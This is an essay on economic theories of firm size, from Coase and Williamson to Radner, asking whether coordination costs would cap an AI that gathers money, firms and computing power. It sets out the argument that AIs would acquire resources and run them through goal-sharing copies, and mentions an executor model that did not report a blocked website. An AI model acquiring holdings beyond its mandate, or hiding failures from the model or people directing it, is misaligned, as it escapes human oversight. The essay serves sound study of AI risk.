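# Limits on firm size from information processing, and whether they would bind an AI that controls large holdings

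## Why would limits on firm size matter for an AI that gathers resources?

A firm is an organisation that produces goods or services under a common direction, such as a bakery or a carmaker. A large firm can save money by spreading the cost of a factory or a design over more units and by buying materials in bulk. Yet firms do stop growing, and economists explain this partly by the difficulty of running a large organisation. The more a firm does, the more effort it puts into finding out what is happening, deciding what to do, and making separate decisions fit together. Its *coordination cost* is the time, effort and error involved in making those decisions fit together. *Diseconomies of scale* occur when cost per unit rises, or output per worker falls, as an organisation grows.

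Limits on firm size also come up in debates about advanced AI. Several writers argue that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather money, firms, land, machines and computing power (*holdings*, for short). If size itself makes firms less efficient, perhaps it would do the same to an AI with very large holdings, and past some point the AI would have little reason to want more. Other writers think an AI could staff all its holdings with copies of itself and avoid most of this problem. Who is right depends a good deal on why size makes firms less efficient.

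### Coase's question

Economists in the 1930s usually described an economy coordinated by prices. If steel fetches more in shipbuilding than in construction, it moves to the shipyards, and nobody has to plan it. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, pointed out that this description fails inside a company, where a workman moves from one department to another because someone orders him to. The economy is therefore coordinated by both prices and orders, and Coase wanted to know what determines which one is used.

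Coase argued that firms exist because using the market has costs. A buyer has to find out the going price and negotiate a contract, then do both again for the next exchange. An employment contract replaces many such bargains with one, in which the worker agrees to follow directions, within certain limits, for agreed pay. Since organising work inside a firm saves these costs, Coase asked, "Why is not all production carried on by one big firm?"

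A firm grows until organising one more transaction inside the firm costs as much as carrying it out on the open market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise it. Suppose, for example, that each purchase on the market costs $10 in searching and bargaining. Organising the first transaction inside the firm costs about $2, and each further one costs a cent more than the last. The firm will organise about 800 transactions itself and buy the rest on the market.

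Firm size is limited only if the inside cost rises as the firm grows, and Coase gave three reasons why it might. Organising may get harder as the number of transactions increases. The person in charge may make more mistakes, putting people and materials where they are worth less than they would be elsewhere. And some inputs may become more expensive for a large firm. For instance, able managers may prefer to run their own small business and ask for more pay to head a department in someone else's. Coase expected organising costs and mistakes to increase as a firm's transactions spread over more places, became less alike, or faced more frequent price changes. He thought transactions tend to become more spread out and varied as a firm grows.

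A technology that improves coordination both inside firms and between them can make firms larger or smaller. Coase wrote that the telephone and the telegraph would tend to enlarge firms because they make it cheaper to organise at a distance, but he added in a footnote that the telephone also makes it cheaper to deal with outsiders. In the invented example, a telephone that halves the rate at which inside costs climb would double the firm from 800 to 1,600 transactions. If the same telephone also cut the cost of a market purchase to $5, the firm would instead shrink to 600.

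### Information costs and incentive costs

The costs that rise inside a firm belong to two families, and most of the disagreement about AI comes from treating them as one.

*Information costs* arise even when everybody wants the same thing. Attention is scarce, messages take time, and summaries leave things out. Large firms cope by forming a *hierarchy*, in which each manager directs a few people below and answers to someone above. The number of subordinates one manager directs is the *span of control*. With a span of ten, 10,000 workers need 1,000 supervisors, 100 managers, ten directors and one head. News from the shop floor then passes through a supervisor, a manager and a director before it reaches the head, and each of them shortens it, delays it and sometimes garbles it.

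*Incentive costs* arise because employees have aims of their own. An owner who hires a manager faces a *principal–agent problem*: the manager knows more about the work than the owner does, and would rather have an easy life or a bigger department than increase the owner's profit. Audits, bonuses, approval procedures and office politics are all incentive costs.

*Limits of Firm Size* (Canbäck, 1997), a survey of this literature, summarises four disadvantages of size that the economist Oliver Williamson listed some time after he built a mathematical model of what gets lost between levels. Information becomes distorted as it passes between layers. Senior managers become insulated from both their staff and their shareholders, and begin to serve their own interests. Employees who cannot see what their work is for stop caring about it. Pay comes to depend on tenure and position instead of merit.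 Only the distortion is purely a matter of information. Employees' indifference is a mixed case, because they lose motivation when they don't understand the purpose of their work, so problems of information and motivation overlap somewhat in practice.

When Canbäck surveyed the field, he judged the disadvantages of size to be significant but found that they had "never been quantified coherently". Nobody had measured how much each of the two families of disadvantages contributes. This matters because copying an AI might remove nearly all of one family and leave much of the other.

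### The analogy, premise by premise

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called such tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His paper is the standard early statement of the claim that most goals give an agent reason to gain resources. The reasoning is that more money, machines and computing power usually help an agent do whatever it is trying to do. The exceptions are rather special goals, such as using as few resources as possible, an example given in the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*.

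An AI's desire for more resources might not diminish the way a person's does. Most people would refuse to stake everything they own on a coin toss that might double it, because a second fortune is worth less to them than the first. States treat territory similarly. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) observed that an AI need not have preferences like these. If its goal is to make as much of something as possible, the billionth unit may count for as much as the first.

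Limits on firm size would supply a brake of another sort, one that works whatever the AI's goal. The argument by analogy goes like this:

1. Holdings need decisions. A factory or a data centre stays productive only while someone keeps deciding what to do with it.
2. These decisions must fit together, or one part of the holdings will waste what another part produces.
3. The cost of fitting them together grows faster than the holdings do.
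4. An AI would face the same growth in cost.
5. So beyond some size, further holdings would cost the AI more than they bring, and it would have no reason to acquire them.

The step to the conclusion needs a little more than it appears to. It is not enough that coordination costs outgrow the holdings; the cost of coordinating one more asset has to climb past what that asset brings in. Say each asset yields $100 a year. If coordinating each new asset costs a cent more than coordinating the one before, growth stops being worthwhile at about 10,000 assets. If the cost goes up by a cent only each time the holdings double, growth stops being worthwhile after some 10,000 doublings, which is to say never, since the universe does not contain that many things to own. Both cases satisfy the third premise. An argument of this kind can therefore show that a limit exists without showing that it lies anywhere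 near the sizes people worry about. (An AI that did stop at a limit might also hold a very great deal by then.)

The third premise is fairly uncontroversial for human organisations, and some people who reject the conclusion accept the premise. One is Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI risk. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) accepted that coordination costs among humans increase faster than the number of people involved, and that this is why companies stop growing at a certain size. But Dai denied that the same would be true of an AI.

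### The reply from copying

A current AI model consists of its *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights can duplicate them exactly and run many instances of the model, each called a *copy*. While running, each copy also has a *context*, a limited amount of text and data that may differ from every other copy's. Copies with the same weights are therefore alike in skill and disposition, but one may know things that another does not.

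Bostrom argued that groups of humans are inefficient partly because a large group can hardly ever achieve complete uniformity of purpose. A "copy clan", his term for a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, would not have this problem. He noted that bureaucracy and agency problems hold back large human organisations, and would also hold back a leading AI project for as long as humans ran it. But an AI's own parts need not have preferences that diverge from those of the whole. Parts that shared its preferences would not defect to a competitor, sell secrets or plot against each other. Human conspirators must fear such plots, because if sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and shut out the rest, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the other twenty-five, and everyone involved can foresee this.

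Bostrom wrote only that an AI "might avoid some of these scale diseconomies", by which he meant incentive costs. The claim also depends on what sort of goal the AI's copies share. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) specify that copying yields identically motivated agents when the goals are *non-indexical*, which means that they do not refer to whoever holds them. A thousand copies with the goal "Let this forest survive" would be allies, whereas copies with the goal "Let me be rich" would compete because each would want the wealth for itself.

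Bostrom suggested that a billion copies could periodically synchronise their databases, so that every copy knows whatever any copy learned in the past hour, provided they store what they know in a standard format. Merging may be harder for emulations, which are programs that reproduce individual human brains. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* argued that groups of related emulations would gain in internal coordination. The economist Robin Hanson's reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, argued that once copies have adapted to different tasks, there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind with all the adaptations, and that the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than the specialist. Dai thought this a bigger handicap for emulations than for AI designed from scratch, whose copies could probably specialise and keep their values.

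An exchange under Dai's post comes closest to comparing the two families of cost, though neither participant had any measurements. Dai had argued that a company whose workers were all AIs loyal to one chief executive would eliminate almost all of the costs that come from differing values, such as monitoring, auditing and haggling over private information. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that when he worked at large companies, his aims didn't conflict with the company's, but its plan, so far as it had one, was too large and complex for him to understand. Perfectly loyal workers might have the same trouble. Dai answered that a firm of loyal workers could split into divisions that each run like a separate company, with a head office that steps in only for the rare gains from joint action, so nobody would need to understand the whole plan. By the end, Shah had become more convinced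 that principal–agent problems are the larger part of the cost. Dai kept some doubt, because Hanson had once remarked that even perfectly matched values are consistent with quite poor coordination, and Dai could not find where Hanson had explained why.

The fullest description of a company without these costs is *What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel, 2025), which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel developed with the economics researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Patel imagines a firm that can copy AIs able to do basically anything a human can. His example is Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees and learns about most of the company from filtered reports. An AI version of Pichai could replace all 30,000 middle managers with copies of itself, which would review every piece of code and conduct every negotiation in line with a single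 vision. Patel sees no principal–agent problem inside such a firm, since every manager shares the chief executive's goals and judgement.

To solve the problem of information as well as incentives, Patel adds a central AI that keeps sending out specialised copies and reabsorbing what they learn. It could reabsorb this knowledge through summaries, direct edits to the weights, or *latent representations*, the numerical states inside a model, passed on without first being turned into words. He expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". This claim is bolder than the one about incentives. More copies give a firm more attention in total, but what one copy learns reaches the others only if it is communicated, and the channels Patel describes would have to work far better than summaries do. In a footnote he also considers the opposite policy of keeping communication in discrete symbols,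 because a narrow channel forces the sender to boil information down to what matters.

Patel uses Coase to conclude that firms will probably become much larger, because the cheaper it is to transact inside a firm, the bigger the firm. This holds if the cost of using the market stays the same, but Coase's footnote about the telephone gives reason to doubt that it will. Patel also does not think that one giant firm is inevitable. Following the essayist Gwern Branwen, he argues that internal planning needs an outside measure of success, which profit and loss provide. A firm that grows too large may optimise for things that no customer wants and find out late, and loyal staff and fast communication would not obviously prevent this.

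Patel's essay is the most detailed account of how an AI might escape the limits on firm size, but he labels it loose speculation and gives a 25% chance that it roughly describes how such firms will work. Individual parts of it may well be more likely to be right than the whole.

### Owning and running

The analogy between firms and holdings blurs the difference between owning an asset and running it. Owning an asset means having the final say over it, while running it means making the frequent decisions that keep it productive. A pension fund may own shares in thousands of companies without running any of them.

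In Coase's definition, a firm extends as far as someone directs the work, so his limit is on how much a firm can manage. Economists more commonly define a firm by ownership, and Canbäck notes the awkward result that a holding company with no control over its operating units still counts as one firm, however many units it has. Coase's argument doesn't limit how large such a company can grow. The first premise of the analogy, that holdings need decisions, is therefore true of the assets but doesn't specify who must make the decisions. An AI could own land, shares and data centres and pay others to run them.

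An AI that hired people or other AIs to run its assets would face the incentive problems that copying was supposed to remove, since those it hired would have aims of their own. Patel expects automation to intensify this principal–agent problem, because the AI managers in his automated firm suddenly know everything while the outside shareholders know as little as they do now. An AI in the shareholders' position could avoid it by installing its own copies as managers, but it would then be running the assets again and would have to process the information that requires.

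## How does passing orders through managers limit a firm's size?

An owner with ten employees can tell each of them what to do. In a larger firm, orders pass down through the same layers of managers that pass information up. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) asked how profit changes if a small share of a superior's intentions is lost each time information or orders pass between levels. He called this *control loss*. An AI that staffed its firms with its own copies would probably still need to pass information and orders between them, so it could suffer control loss too.

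### Bartlett's chains

Williamson took his evidence that messages decay from the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett. In experiments published in 1920 and 1932, Bartlett used *serial reproduction*, in which one person passes a story or an argument to a second, who passes it to a third, and so on. Opinions came out reversed, and Bartlett reported that "names and numbers rarely survive intact for more than a few reproductions". In a version with drawings, eighteen people in turn redrew the previous person's sketch, and an owl became a recognisable cat. Participants were often satisfied with their versions and believed they had dropped only unimportant details, and a manager who felt the same way would see no reason to check the message.

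Later work supports Bartlett. van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, quote a review which found that longer chains produced more errors in virtually every experiment of this type. The errors also tend to lean the same way rather than cancel out. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* describes experiments in which each person learned a mathematical relationship from the previous one. Whatever relationship the first person saw, the chain drifted towards forms that people find natural, such as a straight rising line.

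It is less clear how far Bartlett's findings apply to a firm, because managers write things down, can ask what an order meant, and mostly deal with material they understand. His work gave Williamson a good reason to think that some information is lost at each level, but no estimate of how much.

### Williamson's model

A firm can be modeled as a pyramid with *n* levels and one person at the top. Each manager directs *s* people, so the bottom level has s^(n−1) workers, who do all the production. The *compliance parameter*, α, is the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. It lies between 0 and 1.

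Losses compound as an order passes down through managers. If 90% of an order survives the first hand-over and 95% of what is left survives the second, the worker receives 85.5% of it. Williamson assumed that the same fraction, α, survives every hand-over. A firm with n levels has n − 1 hand-overs, so each production worker does α^(n−1) of what the head would want. With s direct subordinates per manager, the firm has s^(n−1) production workers. If one perfectly directed worker makes one unit of output, the firm makes (αs)^(n−1) units.

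Each unit sells at a price P and costs r in materials and other non-wage expenses. Production workers earn w₀, and each level above them earns β times as much as the level below. Adding up the wages of the whole pyramid gives almost exactly w₀·s^n/(s − β), once we ignore a very small term. The firm's net revenue is therefore

(P − r)(αs)^(n−1) − w₀·s^n/(s − β)

To find the best number of levels, treat n as if it could take any value and look for the point where a further increase adds as much to wages as to revenue. Setting the derivative to zero gives

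(P − r)(αs)^(n−1)·ln(αs) = w₀·s^n·ln(s)/(s − β)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing both sides by (P − r)·s^(n−1)·ln(αs) leaves α^(n−1) alone on the left:

α^(n−1) = [w₀/(P − r)] × [s/(s − β)] × [ln s/ln(αs)]

Taking logarithms then gives the best number of levels, n*:

n* = 1 + [ln(w₀/(P − r)) + ln(s/(s − β)) + ln(ln s/ln(αs))] / ln α

Suppose that each manager directs ten people, each level earns half as much again as the one below (β = 1.5), and a production worker's wage is a third of the margin P − r. The formula then gives these sizes:

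| α | Best number of levels (n*) | Production workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.2 | about 140 |
| 0.8 | 4.7 | about 5,500 |
| 0.9 | 9.4 | about 275 million |
| 0.95 | 18.8 | about 650 quadrillion |

A real firm has a whole number of levels. If α = 0.8, a firm with four levels earns a profit equal to the wages of about 360 production workers. With five levels and 10,000 production workers, its profit rises to about 520 wages. Adding a sixth level would produce a loss of more than 19,000 wages.

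The collapse happens because each production worker brings in less as the pyramid gets taller but costs the firm almost the same, about 1.18 wages including a share of all the managers' pay. With five levels, each worker does 41% of what the head wants, which brings in 1.23 wages. With six levels, each does 33%, which brings in 0.98 wages. The firm then loses money on every worker, and it has ten times as many workers as it had with five levels.

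If α were 1, each worker would bring in three times their wage however large the firm was, and each new level would multiply profit by about ten. So in this model, only control loss stops the firm from growing.

The limit is extremely sensitive to α. Halving the loss at each hand-over, from 20% to 10%, makes the best workforce about 50,000 times larger. The limit is a million production workers when α is about 0.865. Somewhat above that value, the model describes firms that could not exist, because Williamson's price P stays the same however much the firm sells. A firm with 275 million workers would run out of customers long before loss of control limited its size.

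Lower wages also raise the limit. With α at 0.8, halving wages relative to the margin increases the optimal workforce from 5,500 to about seven million. This could matter for AI copies if running them costs much less than paying human employees.

A wider span would also help, because it means fewer levels. A hundred workers need three levels if each manager directs ten people and four if each directs five. But a manager with more subordinates has less time for each, which may lower α, and one person's attention limits how many a manager can handle.

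### Why shared aims do not remove the loss

Williamson stressed that control loss would occur even if subordinates had exactly the same objectives as their superiors, and would be worse if they did not. One reason is that adding a level of management means every message is passed on one more time, with another chance of error. The other is that a top executive who is already fully occupied can learn about the new parts of the firm only by giving up some detail about the old ones.

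Other theories of firm size do depend on conflicting aims. McAfee and McMillan (1990), in *Organizational diseconomies of scale*, derived a limit from self-interest. A subordinate who knows more than the boss can use that knowledge to get extra pay, and the boss distorts pay to recover some of it. The resulting inefficiency depends on the length of the hierarchy. Copies that shared their owner's goals would escape this limit, but Williamson's would still apply.

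AI systems already show losses of this sort. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) examines search systems in which one model, the orchestrator, assigns tasks to another, the executor. In one case the orchestrator needed figures on economic growth and sent the executor to the World Bank's website. The site blocked automated visitors, but the executor did not report this, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked too. This failure did not require either model to have an aim of its own. Orchestrators also sometimes treated correct work as unreliable, and both problems were more common with delegation than when a single model did everything.

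So copying would not bring α to 1, but it might still raise the limit on firm size substantially. In Williamson's model, α combines garbling and disobedience, so removing either one raises it. Suppose each hand-over loses 10% to garbling and another 10% to conflicting aims. With these invented figures, α is 0.81 and the best workforce is about 9,700. If the firm then replaces its staff with copies that want what the owner wants but garble just as much as before, α rises to 0.9 and the best workforce to 275 million. Williamson's argument still applies to copies with shared goals, but the limit may be too large to matter.

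*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same multiplication to chains of AI agents. It assumes that each step loses 3% of the user's intent, so the loss is 14% over five steps and 26% over ten. Losing a quarter of the intent is a problem for anyone running such a chain, but it hardly limits size, because ten hand-overs are enough to direct ten billion production workers if each manager directs ten subordinates.

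In human organisations it can be hard to tell garbling from disobedience. In the 1980s, one of the 2015 article's two authors came across a United Nations soil survey in Sierra Leone. The local government never provided the promised transport, and all work stopped after a few months, but the foreign experts were still there two or three years later. Somebody in the hierarchy had apparently decided not to tell his superior, and the people at the top, who watched spending closely, did not know that the project was producing nothing. If every official had wanted the survey to succeed, the news would probably have got through, though a report that covered only spending could still have hidden it.

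### The dispute over the result

Calvo and Wellisz (1978) argued in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* that Williamson's limit depends on how supervision works. The height of the hierarchy may limit a firm's size if workers can tell when their supervisor is checking on them, but it does not if they can't tell.

*The Theory of the Firm* (Holmstrom and Tirole, 1987) uses a simplified version of the model to show how a firm can grow without limit. An employee either works, at a personal cost of $1 in effort, or shirks. A supervisor with s subordinates checks each of them with probability 1/s, and anyone caught shirking loses the wage. The wage must be at least s dollars to make working worthwhile. A supervisor with more subordinates therefore has to pay each of them more, because each is less likely to be caught shirking.

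Suppose each worker produces $8. A supervisor does best by employing four workers at $4 each, which leaves 4 × (8 − 4) = $16. Someone who supervises such supervisors does best by employing eight of them at $8 each, which leaves 8 × (16 − 8) = $64. The next level up employs 32 people and is left with $1,024. Each new level is worth more than the last, so the firm should never stop adding them. But if each worker produced only $2, the first supervisor would be left with $1, and it would be better not to hire anyone. So in this model the best size is either one person or infinity. Holmstrom and Tirole called this "not very satisfactory" and noted that it depends heavily on the assumed method of supervision.

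In this firm, messages are never garbled and anyone who works does exactly the right thing, so the only question is whether people work. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn object that control requires directing workers as well as making them work, and they are right that this is a different subject from Williamson's. The result is of little use for copies that share their owner's goals, because it shows how a firm might grow despite shirking, and such copies would not shirk.

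Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also say that Camacho and White's *A Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size* (1981) refuted Calvo and Wellisz mathematically. The reply cannot have settled the matter for everyone, since Holmstrom and Tirole still used Calvo and Wellisz's model as an illustration six years later.

Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller made a more relevant challenge in 1980 by questioning the compounding itself. In their model, as van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn describe it, the message at each level equals b times the message from the level above, plus a random error. Errors add up along the chain instead of multiplying, and good monitoring can bring b below one. They concluded that an organisation could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because a copy would have to be more faithful to the original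 than the original itself.

Whether errors add or multiply makes little difference. A 2% loss at each of ten hand-overs comes to 20% if the losses add and 18% if they compound. The limit disappears only if later levels correct the mistakes of earlier ones. This seems possible, because a copyist can improve on the damaged version they received, even though they cannot improve on the original. A clerk who reads "delivr 500 tonnes" will write "deliver", because the word contains more letters than the clerk needs to recognise it. If "500" should have been "600", the clerk cannot correct it in the same way unless the message gives the quantity twice.

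### A simulation in which control collapses

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn went further than Williamson and argued that every organisation, whatever its size, must eventually become uncontrollable, meaning that the people in charge know too little to work out what is wrong. Their simulation has one extremely intelligent boss and one honest, obedient worker. In each cycle, the boss gives orders and asks questions that are as good as her information allows. The worker answers, and the boss bases her next orders and questions on those answers. A little noise affects the messages in both directions.

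They report ten runs of 100 decision periods each. In eight, control stayed high for a while and then collapsed suddenly, unpredictably and permanently. The other two collapsed when the authors ran them for longer. The authors expect the same in a partnership without bosses, because its members still have to rely on a central person to find out who knows what.

The collapse comes from assuming that the quality of the worker's answer depends on the quality of the boss's question raised to the power of 1.2. In an earlier version, the two were simply proportional, and control went up and down without ever collapsing. The authors thought this unrealistic and added the exponent, so a question that is 90% right gets an answer that is only 88% right, even before any noise. They justify the change with experiments by Bartlett and others in which people distorted material more when it made less sense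 to them. These experiments support an exponent above one, but none of them gives a value of 1.2.

The exponent matters so much because it determines whether shortfalls in information grow by themselves. When information is nearly perfect, an exponent of 1.2 makes any shortfall about a fifth larger in each cycle. The worker also volunteers some extra information, which restores 0.3 percentage points per cycle in the published program. A shortfall of less than about 1.5 points therefore closes, while a larger one keeps growing even without further noise. With an exponent of one, shortfalls do not grow by themselves, and the extra information closes them.

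In this model, repair is a small, fixed amount, however wrong the boss is. If she instead inspected the shop floor herself and closed more than a sixth of whatever gap had opened in each cycle, this would outweigh the growth, and small gaps would shrink again. The authors accept that cross-checks and additional sources help, but maintain that they only postpone the end. The simulation doesn't establish this, and the authors say that it "does not prove anything". It does show that a boss who relies on subordinates for both her answers and her idea of what to ask is in a dangerous position, even if everyone is loyal.

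### What error correction does to α

Engineers have largely solved a similar problem in computers. Bits flip in transmission and in memory, so engineers add redundant information that lets the receiver find and repair mistakes. In the simplest *error-correcting code*, the sender transmits every bit three times and the receiver takes the majority. If 1% of bits flip at random, only about 0.03% are still wrong after this correction. Repairing the message at every hand-over keeps errors from building up.

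AI copies can also forward a text word for word without extra effort, but the message can change when a copy has to rephrase it. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small language models translate short English documents into another language and back a hundred times. One news item was about a lorry driver fined after his load of slabs fell on a bend and wrecked a passing car. After a hundred rounds through Thai, it was about a small car that received compensation for colliding with a rock. Bartlett found similar distortions when people passed stories along a chain.

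But in one of their tests, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level. That test used French as the other language and a temperature close to zero, which means there was little randomness in the model's choice of words. Williamson assumed the same percentage loss at each hand-over, but here nearly all the loss came at the beginning, perhaps because the text had settled into a form that the model could reproduce without further change. Stricter instructions also preserved more of the meaning. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeats a telephone game with fifteen AI agents whose original instructions told them to be as accurate as possible, and finds that meaning decays faster without that instruction. At least part of α can therefore be changed easily, by adjusting the model's settings or instructions.

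*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested error correction along a chain using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With twenty discs this takes 1,048,575 moves. A separate call to a fairly small model made each move and recorded the new position for the next call, so one uncorrected mistake would have spoiled every later move. At each step, the system kept calling the model until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It completed the puzzle without an error.

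Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability p and one particular wrong answer otherwise. The right answer then reaches a lead of k votes first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Without voting, a model that is right 99% of the time would typically fail after about a hundred steps. With a required lead of three votes at each step, it has a 34% chance of completing all one million steps, and with a lead of four it has a 99% chance. The lead needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In a chain of this type, a few extra votes per step can prevent the compounding of errors that limits Williamson's firm.

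Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If p is 0.4, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a correct result to 23%, and a lead of ten reduces it to under 2%. Copies of the same model might well share a misunderstanding, and then asking more of them would make the mistake more likely to win the vote. Human chains may have a similar problem. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* describes an experiment in which people passed information on better after learning from two different demonstrators than after learning twice from one.

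On the puzzle, the copies' mistakes were mostly independent. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps and found none that it got wrong both times. In the full run, the copies repeatedly got some steps wrong, and one step took eighteen rounds to decide. Throwing out very long or badly formatted answers helped, since these were often signs of confusion. But the researchers had supplied the strategy, and each step had one short, exact answer. An instruction to improve a factory's reputation has no such answer, and a misreading could easily look sensible to every copy.

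Human firms can also add redundancy. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* uses simulations of firms with three to eleven levels to assess several ways of doing so, including mentoring and a second hierarchy alongside the first. Adding levels of approval is a poor substitute for voting, because it blocks more bad projects but also rejects more good ones. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) compares two judges who must both approve a project with two who can each approve it alone. If each judge accepts 90% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, requiring both approvals lets through 81% of the good projects and 4% of the bad ones. If either judge can approve, 99% of the good projects and 36% of the bad ones get through.

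A firm could also let everybody read the head's original order instead of passing it down through managers. With an α of 0.8, a worker who reads the original carries out 80% of what the head wants, however many levels there are, compared with 41% for a worker at the end of a five-level chain. In the worked example, workers who read the original would each bring in 2.4 times their wage and cost 1.18 times it at any firm size, so the limit would disappear.

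Passing an order down unchanged works when the same order suits everyone. But if 10,000 people receive the order "cut costs", a warehouse clerk still won't know which shelves to clear. Middle managers have to add that detail, because it isn't in the original order. The head of the firm wouldn't have time to write 10,000 detailed orders herself. Likewise, if 10,000 people sent her accurate reports, somebody would have to summarise them before she could use them.

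## How far can one manager's attention stretch, and what do parallel workers change?

In 1934 the economist Nicholas Kaldor argued that management limits a firm's size even if the firm hires more managers as it grows, because coordinating means comparing each decision with all the others the firm is making or is likely to make. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1999) quotes his conclusion that every decision must "pass through a single brain". Two coordinators who each ran half the firm would still need someone to fit the halves together. Kaldor also observed that this work arises only when conditions change, since otherwise a firm could make one good plan and keep to it. Austin Robinson, another economist of the time, emphasized how long managers take to respond.

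An AI manager can copy itself when it needs a second manager with the same abilities. But adding a copy is not equivalent to increasing the capacity of the first manager, and how much the copy helps depends on the work the manager was doing.

### Copying the manager

Lucas (1978), in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms*, built a theory of firm size on the scarcity of good managers. People differ in managerial talent, and each firm has one manager. A manager of talent x who directs n workers and k units of capital produces

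x · g(f(n, k))

Here f is an ordinary production function, so doubling both workers and capital doubles f. The function g is concave, so each further unit of f adds less output than the last, because the manager's attention has to cover more.

In a simple example without capital, a manager with talent x and n workers produces x·n^0.8, measured in workers' wages. She hires until the last worker adds exactly one wage, which happens at n = (0.8x)^5. A manager with a talent of 3.14 then employs 100 workers, who produce 125 wages' worth of output, and she keeps 25. Someone 10% more talented would employ 161 workers, and someone twice as talented 3,200. Firm size is always finite, but it is very sensitive to talent. The economist Luis Garicano explains that Lucas needed a power function to match Gibrat's law, the observation that a firm's growth rate does not depend on its size.

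If the manager with 100 workers hires another 100, output rises only to 218 and her income falls from 25 to 18. If a copy of her directs the second hundred instead, output is 250 and the two of them together earn 50. A thousand copies could direct 100,000 workers and earn 25,000. The manager was the only fixed input, so copying her removes the limit. Another copy is worth making as long as it costs less than 25 wages to run.

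In Lucas's model, though, a firm is one manager and whatever she controls, so a thousand copies run a thousand firms. Van Zandt and Radner similarly argue that a large firm that reproduces the organisation of several small ones has become several small firms, even if they have a common owner. In their view, joint decisions make an enterprise. Two farmers who buy a big tractor and cultivate their land together have formed one enterprise, even if each still owns his fields.

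An owner who only wants the income will hardly care whether it comes from one firm or a thousand. But copying the manager doesn't coordinate the thousand firms, and Kaldor thought nobody could multiply the ability to coordinate. If he was right, there is a limit to how much central direction can add to large holdings.

### Passing up only the hard problems

A manager can also oversee more if subordinates handle whatever they can. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, wrote in 1924 that routine details never reached him: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

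In 2000 Garicano turned this practice into a theory of hierarchy, which Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, restate and extend to AI. Each worker meets a problem of unknown difficulty and can solve a fraction z of such problems alone. With the rest, the worker asks a more knowledgeable *solver*, and each request takes up a fraction h of the solver's time. The number of workers one solver can support is

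n = 1 / (h(1 − z))

If each request takes a tenth of the solver's time and workers solve 80% of problems themselves, one solver can support 50 workers. If they solve 99%, one solver can support 1,000, and at 99.9%, 10,000. So one person could oversee thousands of AI workers if the workers rarely needed help.

Ide and Talamàs point out that a person's knowledge is useful only when they have time to apply it, whereas an AI model's knowledge can be used on all available computing power at once. If computing power is plentiful and human time is scarce, as they assume, the effect on firm size depends on how much the AI knows. An AI that knows about as much as ordinary workers draws the best human solvers away to supervise AI workers. The remaining human workers rely on less knowledgeable solvers, and firms become smaller. An AI that knows as much as the solvers takes over some of their advisory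 work, and firms become larger.

In this model no firm uses AI as both worker and solver. All the AIs have the same knowledge, so a copy that is stuck on a problem gains nothing by passing it to another copy. In a workforce made up entirely of copies, each would work alone, and there would be no solver whose span could be a limit. Real copies may differ in what they have in context, and an owner might keep a more capable and expensive model for difficult cases. Either would be a reason to pass problems up.

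Garicano's theory explains little about the coordination that worried Kaldor, because in it the answer to each problem doesn't depend on what the other workers are doing. But when a firm divides a budget between 10,000 factories, how much one factory should get depends on what the others could do with the money, so someone has to combine information from all of them.

### Combining 10,000 reports

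Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modeled managers as information processors of limited capacity and worked out how quickly a given number of them can combine a given number of reports. Each processor has a memory, where reports wait, and a register, which holds a running total. In one step it reads one item and adds it to the total. It can then send the total to another processor. Sending takes no time, but the recipient needs a step to add the total to its own. The same procedure works for any task where the grouping of the items does not matter, such as finding the best of many projects.

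The fastest method begins by sharing the reports equally. With N reports and P processors, each processor has reduced its share to a single total after N/P steps. Half the processors then send their totals to the other half, who each add one in a single step. Half of those remaining do the same, and so on until only one total is left. As Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, show, the whole process takes N/P + log₂P steps if the reports divide evenly and P is a power of two. Otherwise, leftover reports join the totals waiting to be combined, and the delay is

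⌊N/P⌋ + ⌈log₂(P + N mod P)⌉

The first pair of brackets means rounding down, the second means rounding up, and N mod P is the number of leftover reports. The middle column below shows the resulting delays for 10,000 reports. The right-hand column shows the delays if all the processors instead send their totals to one extra processor, the boss, who adds them up alone.

| Processors | Steps with the fastest method | Steps if everyone reports to one boss |
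|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,001 |
| 100 | 107 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1,010 |
| 5,000 | 15 | 5,002 |

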